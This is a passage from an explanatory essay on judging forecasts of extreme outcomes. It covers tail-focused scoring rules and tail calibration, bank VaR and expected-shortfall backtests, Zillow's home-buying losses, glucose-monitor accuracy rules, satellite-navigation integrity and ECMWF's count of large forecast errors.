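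Lerch and colleagues found that this weakness is general. If the threshold is above every outcome in the test, the forecast with the lighter tail gets the better score, whatever the true distribution. They drew samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a normal forecast with one halfway between the normal and the true distribution. As the threshold rose, statistical tests based on the weighted CRPS picked the better forecast less often and the normal one more often. In their first simulation, the extremist again had the worst threshold-weighted score, at 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But the perfect forecaster scored barely better than one who issued the same long-run distribution every time (0.018 against 0.019), whereas the ordinary CRPS separated them clearly (0.46 against 0.57).

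They also compared four models of US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Judged only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed less accurate when predicting the current quarter than when predicting a year ahead, which makes little sense. With the threshold-weighted score, three of the four did better on the current quarter than a year ahead, and the fourth did equally well on both.

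A model can have a good weighted score without predicting extremes well. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared AI systems with a leading physics-based one on 2022 temperatures, using each place's previous record for the month as the threshold. For heat two days ahead, an AI system called WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS (lower is better) 20.8% below the physics-based system's. About 99% of that improvement came from cases in which no record fell. When a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3.1% higher than the physics-based system's. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but a user who wants to know how the system performs during record heat needs the score on record cases as well as the weighted score.

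### Splitting squared error by range

Many forecasters issue a single number instead of a distribution. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring such forecasts, but Taggart provides one by splitting the squared error into parts that each emphasize one range of the variable. Forecasting the mean gives the best expected score on every part.

The split comes from thinking about people who use the forecast to make a decision. Suppose an investor can pay θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and buys it if the forecast x is above θ. The decision is right if x and y are on the same side of θ. Otherwise the investor loses |y − θ|, or misses a profit of that size. Adding up this regret over every price between x and y, and doubling it, gives the squared error:

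2 × ∫ |y − θ| dθ = (x − y)².

Counting only the prices above some level a gives the upper part of the score, and the prices below a give the lower part. With a = 10:

| Forecast | Outcome | Lower part | Upper part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 108 | 36 | 144 |
| 16 | 4 | 36 | 108 | 144 |

The mean is the best forecast for an investor facing any single price, so it is also best for any group of prices. Absolute error is simpler to split, because its upper part is however much of the gap between x and y lies above a. If a is 10, the forecast is 4 and the outcome is 16, the upper part is 6 of the 12 units.

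Taggart tested the split on 10,000 simulated cases. System B's errors had a standard deviation of 2 throughout. System A's errors were typically much smaller than System B's when the outcome was well below 10 and much larger when it was well above 10.

| Mean score | System A | System B | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
| Part below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
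| Part above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 | 1.97 to 2.36 |

The overall mean squared errors of A and B are too close to rank the two systems, but A is clearly better in the low range and B in the high range. The score for each range is still an average, so it shows in which range a system does badly but not how its errors are distributed within that range.

### What a score can identify

These repairs raise the more general question of which features of a distribution an averaged score can reward a forecaster for getting right. A feature is called elicitable if some scoring formula gives its correct value, and no other, the best expected score (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015, *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*). The mean and the median are elicitable through squared and absolute error, and any percentile is elicitable through unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low, like the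 charges on wind farms. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.05 per unit when it is below.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, describe a test that every elicitable feature must pass. If two distributions have the same value of the feature, any mixture of them must also have that value, because the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected scores. Variance fails this test because an outcome that is always 0 and one that is always 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25.

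Expected shortfall, the average loss in a stated worst share of cases, fails in the same way. If that share is 5%, a portfolio that always loses 10 has an expected shortfall of 10, and so does one that loses 20 with a probability of 2.5% and otherwise nothing. If a coin toss decides which portfolio an investor gets, the worst 5% consists of losses of 20 (1.25%) and losses of 10 (3.75%), which average 12.5. Therefore, no score can elicit expected shortfall without also eliciting another quantity.

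Fissler and Ziegel proved that a score can elicit it together with value at risk, the percentile of losses at which the worst share begins. The two are connected by the formula

expected shortfall = minimum over v of [v + average of max(loss − v, 0) / 0.05],

in which the best v is the value at risk. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this allows comparisons only between forecasters who report both numbers, which matters for banks because their regulators use these measures.

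### What no score can identify

Brehmer and Strokorb proved that some features of the tail, including the largest possible value and the tail index, are not elicitable even in combination with other features. The tail index describes how heavy a tail is and corresponds to the shape γ in extreme value theory. For both features, a mixture of two distributions has the larger of their two values, however small a share of the mixture the distribution with that value makes up.

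No score can elicit the largest possible value of a distribution. Take one distribution with a maximum of 1 and another with a maximum of 100, and mix a share λ of the second into the first. The correct forecast is 1 when λ is zero and 100 for any λ above zero. If a score did elicit the maximum, a forecast of 1 would have a strictly better expected score than a forecast of 100 when λ is zero. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with λ, so the forecast of 1 would still score better when λ is positive but small enough, even though the correct forecast is then 100. Under mild conditions, asking forecasters to also report any finite number of other features does not help.

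Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem either. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and M a mixture with a share λ of H and the rest G. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of forecast P when the outcomes follow Q. A proper score cannot favour G over M when the outcomes follow M, so

(1 − λ) S(M, G) + λ S(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G, G) + λ S(G, H).

S(M, H) is also at least S(H, H), because H is the best forecast of itself. Substituting this and rearranging gives

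S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The left side is the penalty for forecasting M instead of the truth. The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty approaches zero as λ does. But M's tail is as heavy as H's for every λ above zero.

For example, suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution G with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast replaces 0.1% of G with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The forecast probability of an outcome above 10 rises from less than 10⁻²² to about one in a million, but the expected CRPS rises from 0.564 by about 0.00000001. The penalty is the same in the more dangerous case, when the outcomes follow the mixture and the forecaster overlooks the heavy tail.

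Under the theorem, no proper score, including the threshold-weighted CRPS, guarantees a minimum penalty for getting the tail wrong. Given unlimited data, a score that only the true distribution can optimise would still rank that distribution first. Brehmer and Strokorb add that the tail index is often just a means of estimating a high percentile or expected shortfall, which scores can assess.

### Checking the tail directly

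*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that using many scores at once, so that a forecast with the wrong tail fails at least one of them, does not work either. If a collection of proper scores always imposed some minimum penalty for a tail that is too heavy, its penalties for a tail that is too light would have no upper limit. The collection might detect a wrong tail, but it could not usefully rank two imperfect forecasts.

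Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, keep only the largest outcomes, divide each by the threshold they all exceed, and score the ratios against the power law that each forecast implies. The threshold rises as the data grow, and if the true tail follows a power law, the method identifies the tail index in the long run. In simulations with four candidate values of the index, it was unreliable with 1,000 outcomes. With 100,000, it nearly always identified the correct value for one type of distribution, but for another it did so only when they kept a small share of the outcomes. A heavy tail that affects one case in a million would probably still go unnoticed.

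Allen and colleagues suggest checking the forecasts above a high threshold t without scoring them. They call a forecast tail calibrated if it meets two conditions as t approaches the highest possible outcome:

- **Occurrence:** outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply. If 1,000 forecast probabilities of exceeding t add up to 20 and 30 outcomes exceed it, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts understate the risk.
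- **Severity:** when an outcome y does exceed t, its size is consistent with the forecast. The check calculates (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) for each of these outcomes, and the results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecasts understate how bad extreme events are.

A forecaster needs to pass the checks on both severity and occurrence. One whose probabilities for values above t are all ten times too high can pass on severity but fail on occurrence.

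Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected a weather model's output in two ways, one using a logistic distribution and the other an extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was too light, and it clearly failed both checks at 10 and 15 mm. The extreme value version did far better on the checks. At 15 mm, its p-values were 0.83 for severity and 0.04 for occurrence, where a p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were calibrated.

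The evidence against the logistic version is much stronger than the evidence for the other. Only about 0.5% of outcomes, roughly 400, exceeded 15 mm, and the tests treat these as independent even though one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations. Tail calibration also concerns ever higher thresholds, so passing at 15 mm does not show that the forecasts are reliable at 100 mm. In the 2022 temperature data, only 28 cases of heat exceeded the highest threshold Van Velthoven and colleagues used, and some of those may belong to the same heatwave.

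Opposite errors can also cancel out. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who passes both checks even though their probabilities of extreme outcomes are 50% too high half of the time and 50% too low the other half. Testing groups of cases separately can reveal these errors. A forecast can also pass without being informative. Someone who issues the correct long-run distribution every day is tail calibrated but cannot tell which days are dangerous.

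*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies both checks to AI forecasts of record heat. Researchers have also begun to use these ideas to improve forecasts. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score that a model minimises in training, and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) proposes correcting the tail of the predictions after training.

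## Financial forecasting

A forecaster of share prices can come close to the best available MAE by predicting every day that the price won't change. Suppose daily returns, the percentage changes in price, are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. Predicting no change then gives an MAE of 0.798%. A skilled forecaster who explains 1% of the variance in returns has an MAE of 0.794%, a relative reduction of only 0.5%.

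That small difference can be worth a lot of money. If the skilled forecaster buys when the forecast is positive and bets on a fall when it is negative, the average gain is about 0.08% a day, or 20% over 250 trading days before costs. The forecast of zero never gives a reason to trade.

Profit also depends on what a trading system does with its forecasts. In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) built a system that trades eight US shares using market data and Twitter posts, then altered its inputs, within their historical range, to push the forecasts in a harmful direction. In one case this cut returns from 21.3% to 7.7%. Wrong forecasts alone were not enough to cause a loss, because a rule that buys whenever the forecast is positive makes the same trade whether the forecast is 4% or 2%.

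A bank that holds shares needs to know how much it could lose in a day. A forecast of zero price change contains no information about this, and its mean absolute error is the average size of the daily price changes.

### Heavy tails, crises and leverage

Large losses are far more common in financial markets than a normal distribution implies. Deza and colleagues mention that major financial firms saw events 25 standard deviations from the mean prediction in 2007. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a loss that large is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ per day. Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, such a loss would happen about once in 300 years. That is still too rare to explain several such events in one crisis, so the standard deviation had probably changed.

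Large price changes tend to cluster, and clustering alone can produce heavy tails. In a hypothetical market, returns are normally distributed every day, with a standard deviation of 0.8% on the 95% of days that are calm and 3% on the 5% that are crisis days. Taken together, the returns have a kurtosis of about 12, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A 99% loss limit of 2.63% would be right on average, because losses exceed it on 1% of all days, but they exceed it on 19% of crisis days and on only one calm day in 2,000.

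Many risk models therefore update their estimate of the variance every day. In the simplest common version, called a GARCH model, the estimate for day t is

σ²ₜ = ω + α × r²ₜ₋₁ + β × σ²ₜ₋₁,

where rₜ₋₁ is the previous day's return and ω, α and β are constants fitted to past data. A large price change raises the estimate for the following days, and the effect fades if the market calms down. The model cannot react until after the first large change.

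The table compares the fixed limit with an ideal limit that adjusts before each crisis day. Both models forecast a return of zero. The last row uses the percentile score, which adds a penalty of 0.99 for each percentage point above the limit and 0.01 for each point below it.

| | Fixed limit | Adjusting limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAE of the return forecast | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Limit on calm days | 2.63% | 1.86% |
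| Limit on crisis days | 2.63% | 6.98% |
| Losses above the limit, all days | 1% | 1% |
| Losses above the limit, crisis days | 19% | 1% |
| Average percentile score (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.024 |

Neither the mean absolute error nor the long-run share of losses above the limit distinguishes the two models, but the percentile score is 42% lower for the adjusting limit.

A good score over a whole period is not enough to show which model to trust. In *Model risk measures*, Müller and Righi used GARCH models to forecast the tail losses of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 4,376 daily returns between 2001 and 2018. They concluded that a model can forecast risk well without having low "model risk", the danger of relying on a wrong model. One measure of this danger is the difference between the highest and lowest risk forecasts from several plausible models. Müller and Righi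 also proposed weighting errors by their cost, since underestimating risk leaves losses uncovered, while overestimating it ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere.

Leverage, or investing borrowed money, makes the largest errors even more costly. A fund that borrows $9 for every $1 of its own loses 30% of its own money when its investments fall by 3%, and all of it when they fall by 10%. Suppose the average absolute daily return is 0.8%, so that a forecast of zero has an MAE of 0.8% however returns are distributed. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of a 10% fall on any day is about 10⁻²³. If they follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, such a fall happens about once in 2,400 trading days, or roughly every ten years.

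### The Basel backtest

Bank regulators judge risk models by how often losses exceed a limit, not by the average error of a return forecast. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets standards that national regulators write into their own rules. A bank that wants to use its own model to calculate the capital it needs against trading losses must first pass a backtest, which compares past forecasts with what happened.

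Every day, the model estimates a 99% value at risk (VaR), the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* calls each larger loss an exception and counts the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. The bank makes one count from its actual results and another from the results it would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data also counts as an exception.

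A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the regulator multiplies its capital figure by 1.5. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone (often called yellow), where the multiplier is 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the regulator may also ban the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates how likely each number of exceptions is for a correct model and four faulty ones, if days are independent. Adding up these probabilities by zone gives:

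| True share of days with an exception | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test hardly ever puts a correct model in the red zone and usually catches a model with five times too many exceptions, but it is weak against smaller faults. A model with twice the expected number of exceptions lands in the green zone in 44% of years. The Basel Committee describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is true only of the worse models in the table. It acknowledges that no single cut-off makes both kinds of mistake unlikely, and says this is why it uses three zones.

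A longer test would help. Under the Committee's rule for other sample sizes, the green zone for 1,000 days would allow up to 14 exceptions, and a model with twice the permitted exception rate would stay within that limit only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, during which the bank's positions and probably its model will have changed.

Clustering makes a single year's result even less informative, because the calculation assumes that days are independent. In the imaginary market, the fixed limit of 2.63% has exactly the right long-run rate of exceptions. But a year without crisis days has an 88% chance of producing none, while a year with 50 crisis days produces 9.6 on average, close to the red zone.

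The count also ignores the size of the exceptions. Suppose two banks each have a VaR of $10 million and three exceptions in a year. One loses $11 million each time, and the other loses $11 million, $50 million and $200 million. Both are in the green zone with a multiplier of 1.5. Supervisors do have other information, since banks must document and explain every exception, and a supervisor can question a bank about a serious one.

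The multipliers are meant to correct for the faults found by counting exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR, so the multiplier should rise by the ratio of the 99th percentile to the 98th. For normal losses that ratio is about 1.13, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.70. The Basel Committee cites concern about heavy tails as an important factor in how it chose the increases, but every multiplier is within about 0.02 of the value that normal losses would require. For a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the ratio is 1.30, and five exceptions would require a multiplier of 1.96.

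### From value at risk to expected shortfall

Like the count, VaR does not measure how large losses are beyond its threshold. Suppose a portfolio loses $500 million with a probability of 0.5% and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the possible loss were $5 billion. A trader could take on such a risk without using any of a limit based on VaR.

The Basel Committee's newer rules therefore base capital on 97.5% expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For this portfolio, the $500 million loss makes up a fifth of those outcomes, so the ES is $100 million and rises in proportion to the loss. If losses are normally distributed, the change makes almost no difference, because the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. For a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the ES is about 11% higher than the VaR.

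For insurers, the EU's Solvency II rules use value at risk (VaR), while the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall (ES) (Fernandez-Arjona, 2019, *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance*).

The backtest for banks still uses value at risk. No score can assess forecasts of expected shortfall (ES) on their own, but a bank could compare its average loss on the worst 2.5% of days with the ES it had forecast. A year contains only about six such days, so one large loss would largely determine the average.

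The newer rules also test each trading desk separately. A desk loses the right to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. The limit of 12 is lenient. According to the Committee's table, a desk with exceptions on 5% of days, five times the correct rate, stays within the limit 52% of the time.

Another test compares the whole distribution of a trading desk's profits and losses over 250 days, as calculated by the bank's risk model, with the distribution from the more detailed systems that value its positions. The bank measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. The desk is in the test's green zone if this gap is below 0.09 and the two sets of results rank the days in a similar order. The test checks the middle of the distribution much better than the tail. If the risk model shrinks the losses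 on the five worst days to a tenth of their true size but matches the detailed systems on every other day, the curves differ by at most 5/250 = 0.02. The desk then passes easily, as long as those five days still rank among the worst.

The change to ES has taken a long time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) recounts that the Basel Committee adopted the new framework in 2016, after the 2008 crisis had exposed weaknesses in the old one. The Committee revised it in 2019 and set a starting date of 2022, later moved to 2023. By December 2026, its position in the main markets was as follows:

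| Jurisdiction | State of the new market-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan | In force |
| EU | Start on 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 |
| UK | Standardised approach from 2027, internal models from 2028 |
| US | Proposed in March 2026, with a final vote expected in December |

The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) justifies replacing VaR by saying that ES "better accounts for tail risk". According to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expects the central bank to vote on the final rules by the end of the year. The EU's relief makes comparing distributions a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital, because desks have failed the comparison for reasons that may be unrelated to faults in their models.

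Even where the rules apply, many banks may never use expected shortfall to set their capital, because they can choose the standardised approach, in which regulators prescribe the formula. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both did so. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found that the EU's relief has done little to encourage banks to use their own models. According to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), risk managers expect further reforms to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly.

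### Zillow's home-buying business

A company can also lose a lot of money even if no single error is extreme. The US property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018, planning to resell them within months. In November 2021 it announced it would close this business, Zillow Offers.

In 2021 Zillow put the median error of its public home-value estimates at about 2% for homes listed for sale and about 7% for other homes. The higher figure is more relevant to a company bidding for a home with no asking price. It does not show how large the errors in the worse half were, or whether those estimates were too high or too low.

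In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032.

The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes. Assuming an average home price of $400,000, that is nearly 8% of the price. The comparison is rough because a write-down includes expected losses but not expected gains on other homes. Still, the average loss per home is about the same size as the published median error, so a few enormous mistakes are not needed to explain the write-down.

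The company's errors did not cancel out, and this needs explaining. If they were independent and normally distributed, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10% (a median absolute error of 6.7%), the total error on 9,680 homes at $400,000 each would have a standard deviation of only about $4 million. A loss of $304 million would be about 77 times that.

Errors on homes are not independent, because a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every home at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average error over n homes has a variance of

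σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, only the first term remains. With a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average error stays at about 5% however many homes the company buys. For 9,680 homes, that standard deviation is $194 million. The median error on individual homes is 6.7% with or without the correlation.

Zillow's own explanation fits this account. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The published median error measures the gap between estimates and sale prices, but Zillow Offers also had to predict how prices would change before it resold the homes. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* attributes the closure to the difficulty of forecasting prices months ahead and the amount of capital the business required.

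Unbiased errors can also cause losses, because owners who know roughly what their homes are worth will reject low offers and accept high ones. The company therefore buys mainly the homes it has overvalued. The table shows this effect with the same normally distributed errors, assuming that owners know the true value exactly.

| Company's offer | Owner accepts | Share of offers accepted | Average overpayment |
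|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimate | Any offer | 100% | 0% |
| Its estimate | Down to 5% below true value | 69% | 5.1% |
| Its estimate | Only at or above true value | 50% | 8.0% |
| 10% below its estimate | Only at or above true value | 16% | 5.3% |

In the third row, the average overpayment equals the MAE, as it does for any error distribution that is symmetric around zero. The MAE therefore predicts the loss per purchase here, if the company knows how sellers behave. Once the company lowers its offers by a margin, the average overpayment becomes the mean excess of its errors above that margin, which depends on the tail. A company with heavy-tailed errors would get less protection from lowering its offers.

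Real owners are less certain of their home's value, and some will accept a lower price for a quick sale, so these figures exaggerate the problem. The write-downs do not show how much of Zillow's loss came from selection and how much from the market forecast. RISMedia (2021) put the number of homes under contract at 8,200. If the expected fourth-quarter loss was mostly on those homes, it came to between $29,000 and $32,000 per home, almost the same as in the third quarter. This similarity is weak evidence of a common cause, which could be either selection or the market forecast.

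Zillow's write-downs are weak evidence against the median error as a metric. They don't show that managers relied on it when deciding how many homes to buy, and managers might have missed the risk even with a different summary of the same errors. The 95th percentile error for individual homes, for example, also ignores the direction of the errors and whether they occur together.

A more relevant test would average the signed errors in each quarter, counting only homes whose owners accepted an offer. That test would have had at most 15 cases, one for each full quarter the business had operated. Even if conditions never changed and quarters were independent, the next quarter would have had at least a one in 16 chance of being the worst so far.

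## Medicine, aviation and weather

The rules for glucose monitors and aircraft navigation limit how often large errors may occur, because patients and airline passengers have no protection like the capital a bank can hold against its models' largest errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has no such limit, but it counts its large errors and publishes the result alongside its averages.

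### Glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that estimates blood glucose every few minutes. Some people with diabetes connect theirs to a pump that uses the readings to set insulin doses. Insulin lowers glucose, and very low glucose can cause seizures or death, so a reading that is too high can lead the pump to give a dangerous dose.

Manufacturers advertise accuracy as the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average of

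|reading − blood glucose| / blood glucose.

Recent monitors have a MARD of roughly 8% to 10%. Low readings have little influence on this figure because they are rare. Suppose 4% of the readings in a study are below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the threshold for low glucose. If the average error is 8% on the other readings and 30% on the low ones, the MARD is 8.9%. Cutting the error on low readings to 10% would lower the MARD only to 8.1%.

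The US rule for monitors that can control an insulin pump sets no limit on MARD. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), the order in which the Food and Drug Administration wrote the rule into federal regulations, requires minimum shares of readings within stated margins of a laboratory measurement. For adults, these are:

| Monitor's reading | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
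|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20%. The observed share has to be high enough to show with 95% confidence that the true share exceeds the threshold, so a small study needs a better result than a large one. If readings were independent, a study with no errors beyond the wide margin would need 149 low readings to support the 98% claim and 299 readings in each of the other ranges to support the 99% claims. Errors from the same sensor tend to be correlated, so in practice a study needs more readings.

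Under the rule, the monitor must also never read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when it is below 70. Separate limits cover the direction of change. For example, at most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2.

A monitor with a lower average error can fail the rule while one with a higher average error passes. Suppose the monitor with a MARD of 8.9% is off by 18 mg/dL on every low reading. It fails because none of those readings is within 15 mg/dL of the true value. A monitor that is off by exactly 14% every time has a much higher MARD but meets every accuracy requirement in a large enough study.

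An early US version of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre had a MARD of roughly 10%. But according to its safety information, when the sensor showed 60 mg/dL or less in a clinical study, blood glucose was actually between 81 and 160 mg/dL in 40% of cases. Those errors were all at least 21 mg/dL, so at most 60% of these readings can have been within 15 mg/dL. The pump rule did not apply to this version, whose users set their own doses. The errors made glucose look lower than it was, which is usually less dangerous than making it look higher, although it can lead someone to eat sugar they don't need.

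The rule has its own weakness, because it groups cases by the monitor's reading instead of by true blood glucose. If the monitor shows 80 mg/dL when blood glucose is 60 mg/dL, the case counts as a normal reading with an error of 33%. Up to 30% of normal readings may be wrong by more than 15%, so a monitor could miss half of all low episodes in this way without breaking any accuracy limit. The labelling requirements partly make up for this by requiring manufacturers to describe accuracy in five ranges of blood glucose, including below 54 mg/dL, and to state how often the monitor's alerts miss an event. CLSI's *Performance Metrics for Continuous Interstitial Glucose Monitoring*, a consensus guideline for manufacturers and regulators, also treats alerts and trends separately from the accuracy of single readings.

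The ban on gross errors has the same limitation as any maximum from a test. A study with no gross errors among 3,000 independent low readings supports a claim that at most 0.1% of low readings are grossly wrong. A monitor that reports every five minutes and reads low 4% of the time gives about 4,200 low readings a year, so that rate would still allow four gross errors a year for each wearer.

### Satellite navigation

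Aircraft can descend towards a runway in cloud by following a path calculated from satellite signals. The standards for these approaches set separate requirements for accuracy and integrity. Accuracy describes the typical error. For approaches on which the pilot may descend to 200 feet (60 metres) before seeing the runway, the vertical error must be within about 4 to 6 metres 95% of the time. Integrity concerns the chance that the position is dangerously wrong and the pilot gets no warning. For the same 200-foot approaches, that chance must be at most two in ten million per approach, and a warning must arrive within six seconds.

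The aircraft's receiver cannot measure its own error, so it calculates a **protection level**, a distance that the error should exceed only with the permitted probability. It then compares this with the **alert limit**, the largest error allowed for the approach, which is 35 metres vertically for many of these approaches. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the crew cannot use the approach, even if the actual error is only 1 metre. The dangerous case is when the error is above the alert limit but the protection level is below it.

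In systems that correct GPS signals using a network of ground stations, the vertical protection level is

5.33 × √(s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + … + sₙ²σₙ²).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation assigned to the error in the distance to satellite i. The factor sᵢ is how much that error affects the calculated height, and it depends on where the satellites are in the sky. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million times, which is half of the permitted risk. The approach is available if the square root is 5 metres, which gives a protection level of 26.7 metres, but not if it is 7 metres, which gives 37.3 metres.

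The formula is safe only if the normal distribution does not understate large errors. Engineers therefore use a normal distribution wider than their measured standard deviation implies, so that its chance of exceeding any threshold is at least as high as the true distribution's. This method is called overbounding. If vertical errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre 95% of the time and 3 metres the other 5%, the MAE is 0.88 metres and the overall standard deviation is 1.18 metres.

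| Standard deviation used | Protection level | True chance of a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 metres (measured) | 6.3 metres | 1 in 560 |
| 3 metres (overbound) | 16.0 metres | 1 in 200 million |

Using the measured standard deviation makes the risk about 18,000 times higher than the intended one in ten million. Using the overbound makes the risk lower than necessary, but the resulting protection level will sometimes rule out safe approaches.

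A more exact description of the errors would reduce this drawback, but engineers cannot measure the tail well enough to rely on one. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a claimed exceedance rate of one in ten million requires 30 million independent cases with no exceedance. If errors stay similar for five minutes at a time, one receiver would take about 285 years to collect that many cases. Adding receivers would not shorten this time proportionally, because they share the same satellites and atmospheric disturbances.

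The normal distribution also simplifies the receiver's calculation. If satellite errors are independent and symmetric with a single peak, the receiver can combine the normal distributions that bound each error into one that bounds the position error. The system then only has to give the receiver enough information to work out one standard deviation per satellite. Biased errors need an additional allowance.

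Overbounding deals with ordinary scatter, but a satellite can also develop a fault, such as an unstable clock. If a fault adds 100 metres to the error in one of every million approaches, the MAE rises by a tenth of a millimetre. But if receivers got no warning, these faults alone would be five times as frequent as the integrity requirement allows. Ground stations therefore monitor the signals and warn receivers not to use a faulty satellite.

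Averaging risk can also hide danger. Suppose a severe disturbance in the upper atmosphere occurs on one day in 1,000 and raises the chance of a dangerous undetected error to one in 100,000 per approach, while other days carry no risk. The average risk is one in 100 million, well within the limit, but passengers on the disturbed day face 50 times the permitted risk. The designers of the US system, WAAS, therefore had to meet the limit under the worst conditions they could not rule out.

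By 2000, the errors of WAAS in tests were well within the accuracy requirement of 7.6 metres, but its developers could not yet show that it met the integrity requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration brought in a panel of specialists to work on the proof, and the system did not enter service until July 2003. An aircraft relies on its navigation system during every such approach, so a 95/95 statement like those used in nuclear safety would be far too weak.

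### ECMWF's count of large errors

ECMWF runs its model about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of possible outcomes, called an ensemble. It usually measures these forecasts by averages such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when a forecast gives a single value. Haiden, Richardson and colleagues describe an additional measure in *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*. It is the percentage of temperature forecasts, made five days ahead for weather stations outside the tropics and subtropics, that have a CRPS above 5 degrees Celsius.

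The centre adopted the measure on the advice of a committee that wanted scores closer to users' needs. *Fraction of large forecast errors in global NWP* (Haiden, Ben Bouallegue and Janousek, 2019) explains that average scores describe only the mean of the error distribution, whereas some users care at least as much about how often large errors occur. The measure also helps developers find weaknesses in the model. Many of the large errors occur when cold air lies still near the ground, as in northern Scandinavia in winter (Haiden, 2026), because a small mistake about low cloud, wind or snow can then change the forecast temperature a great deal.

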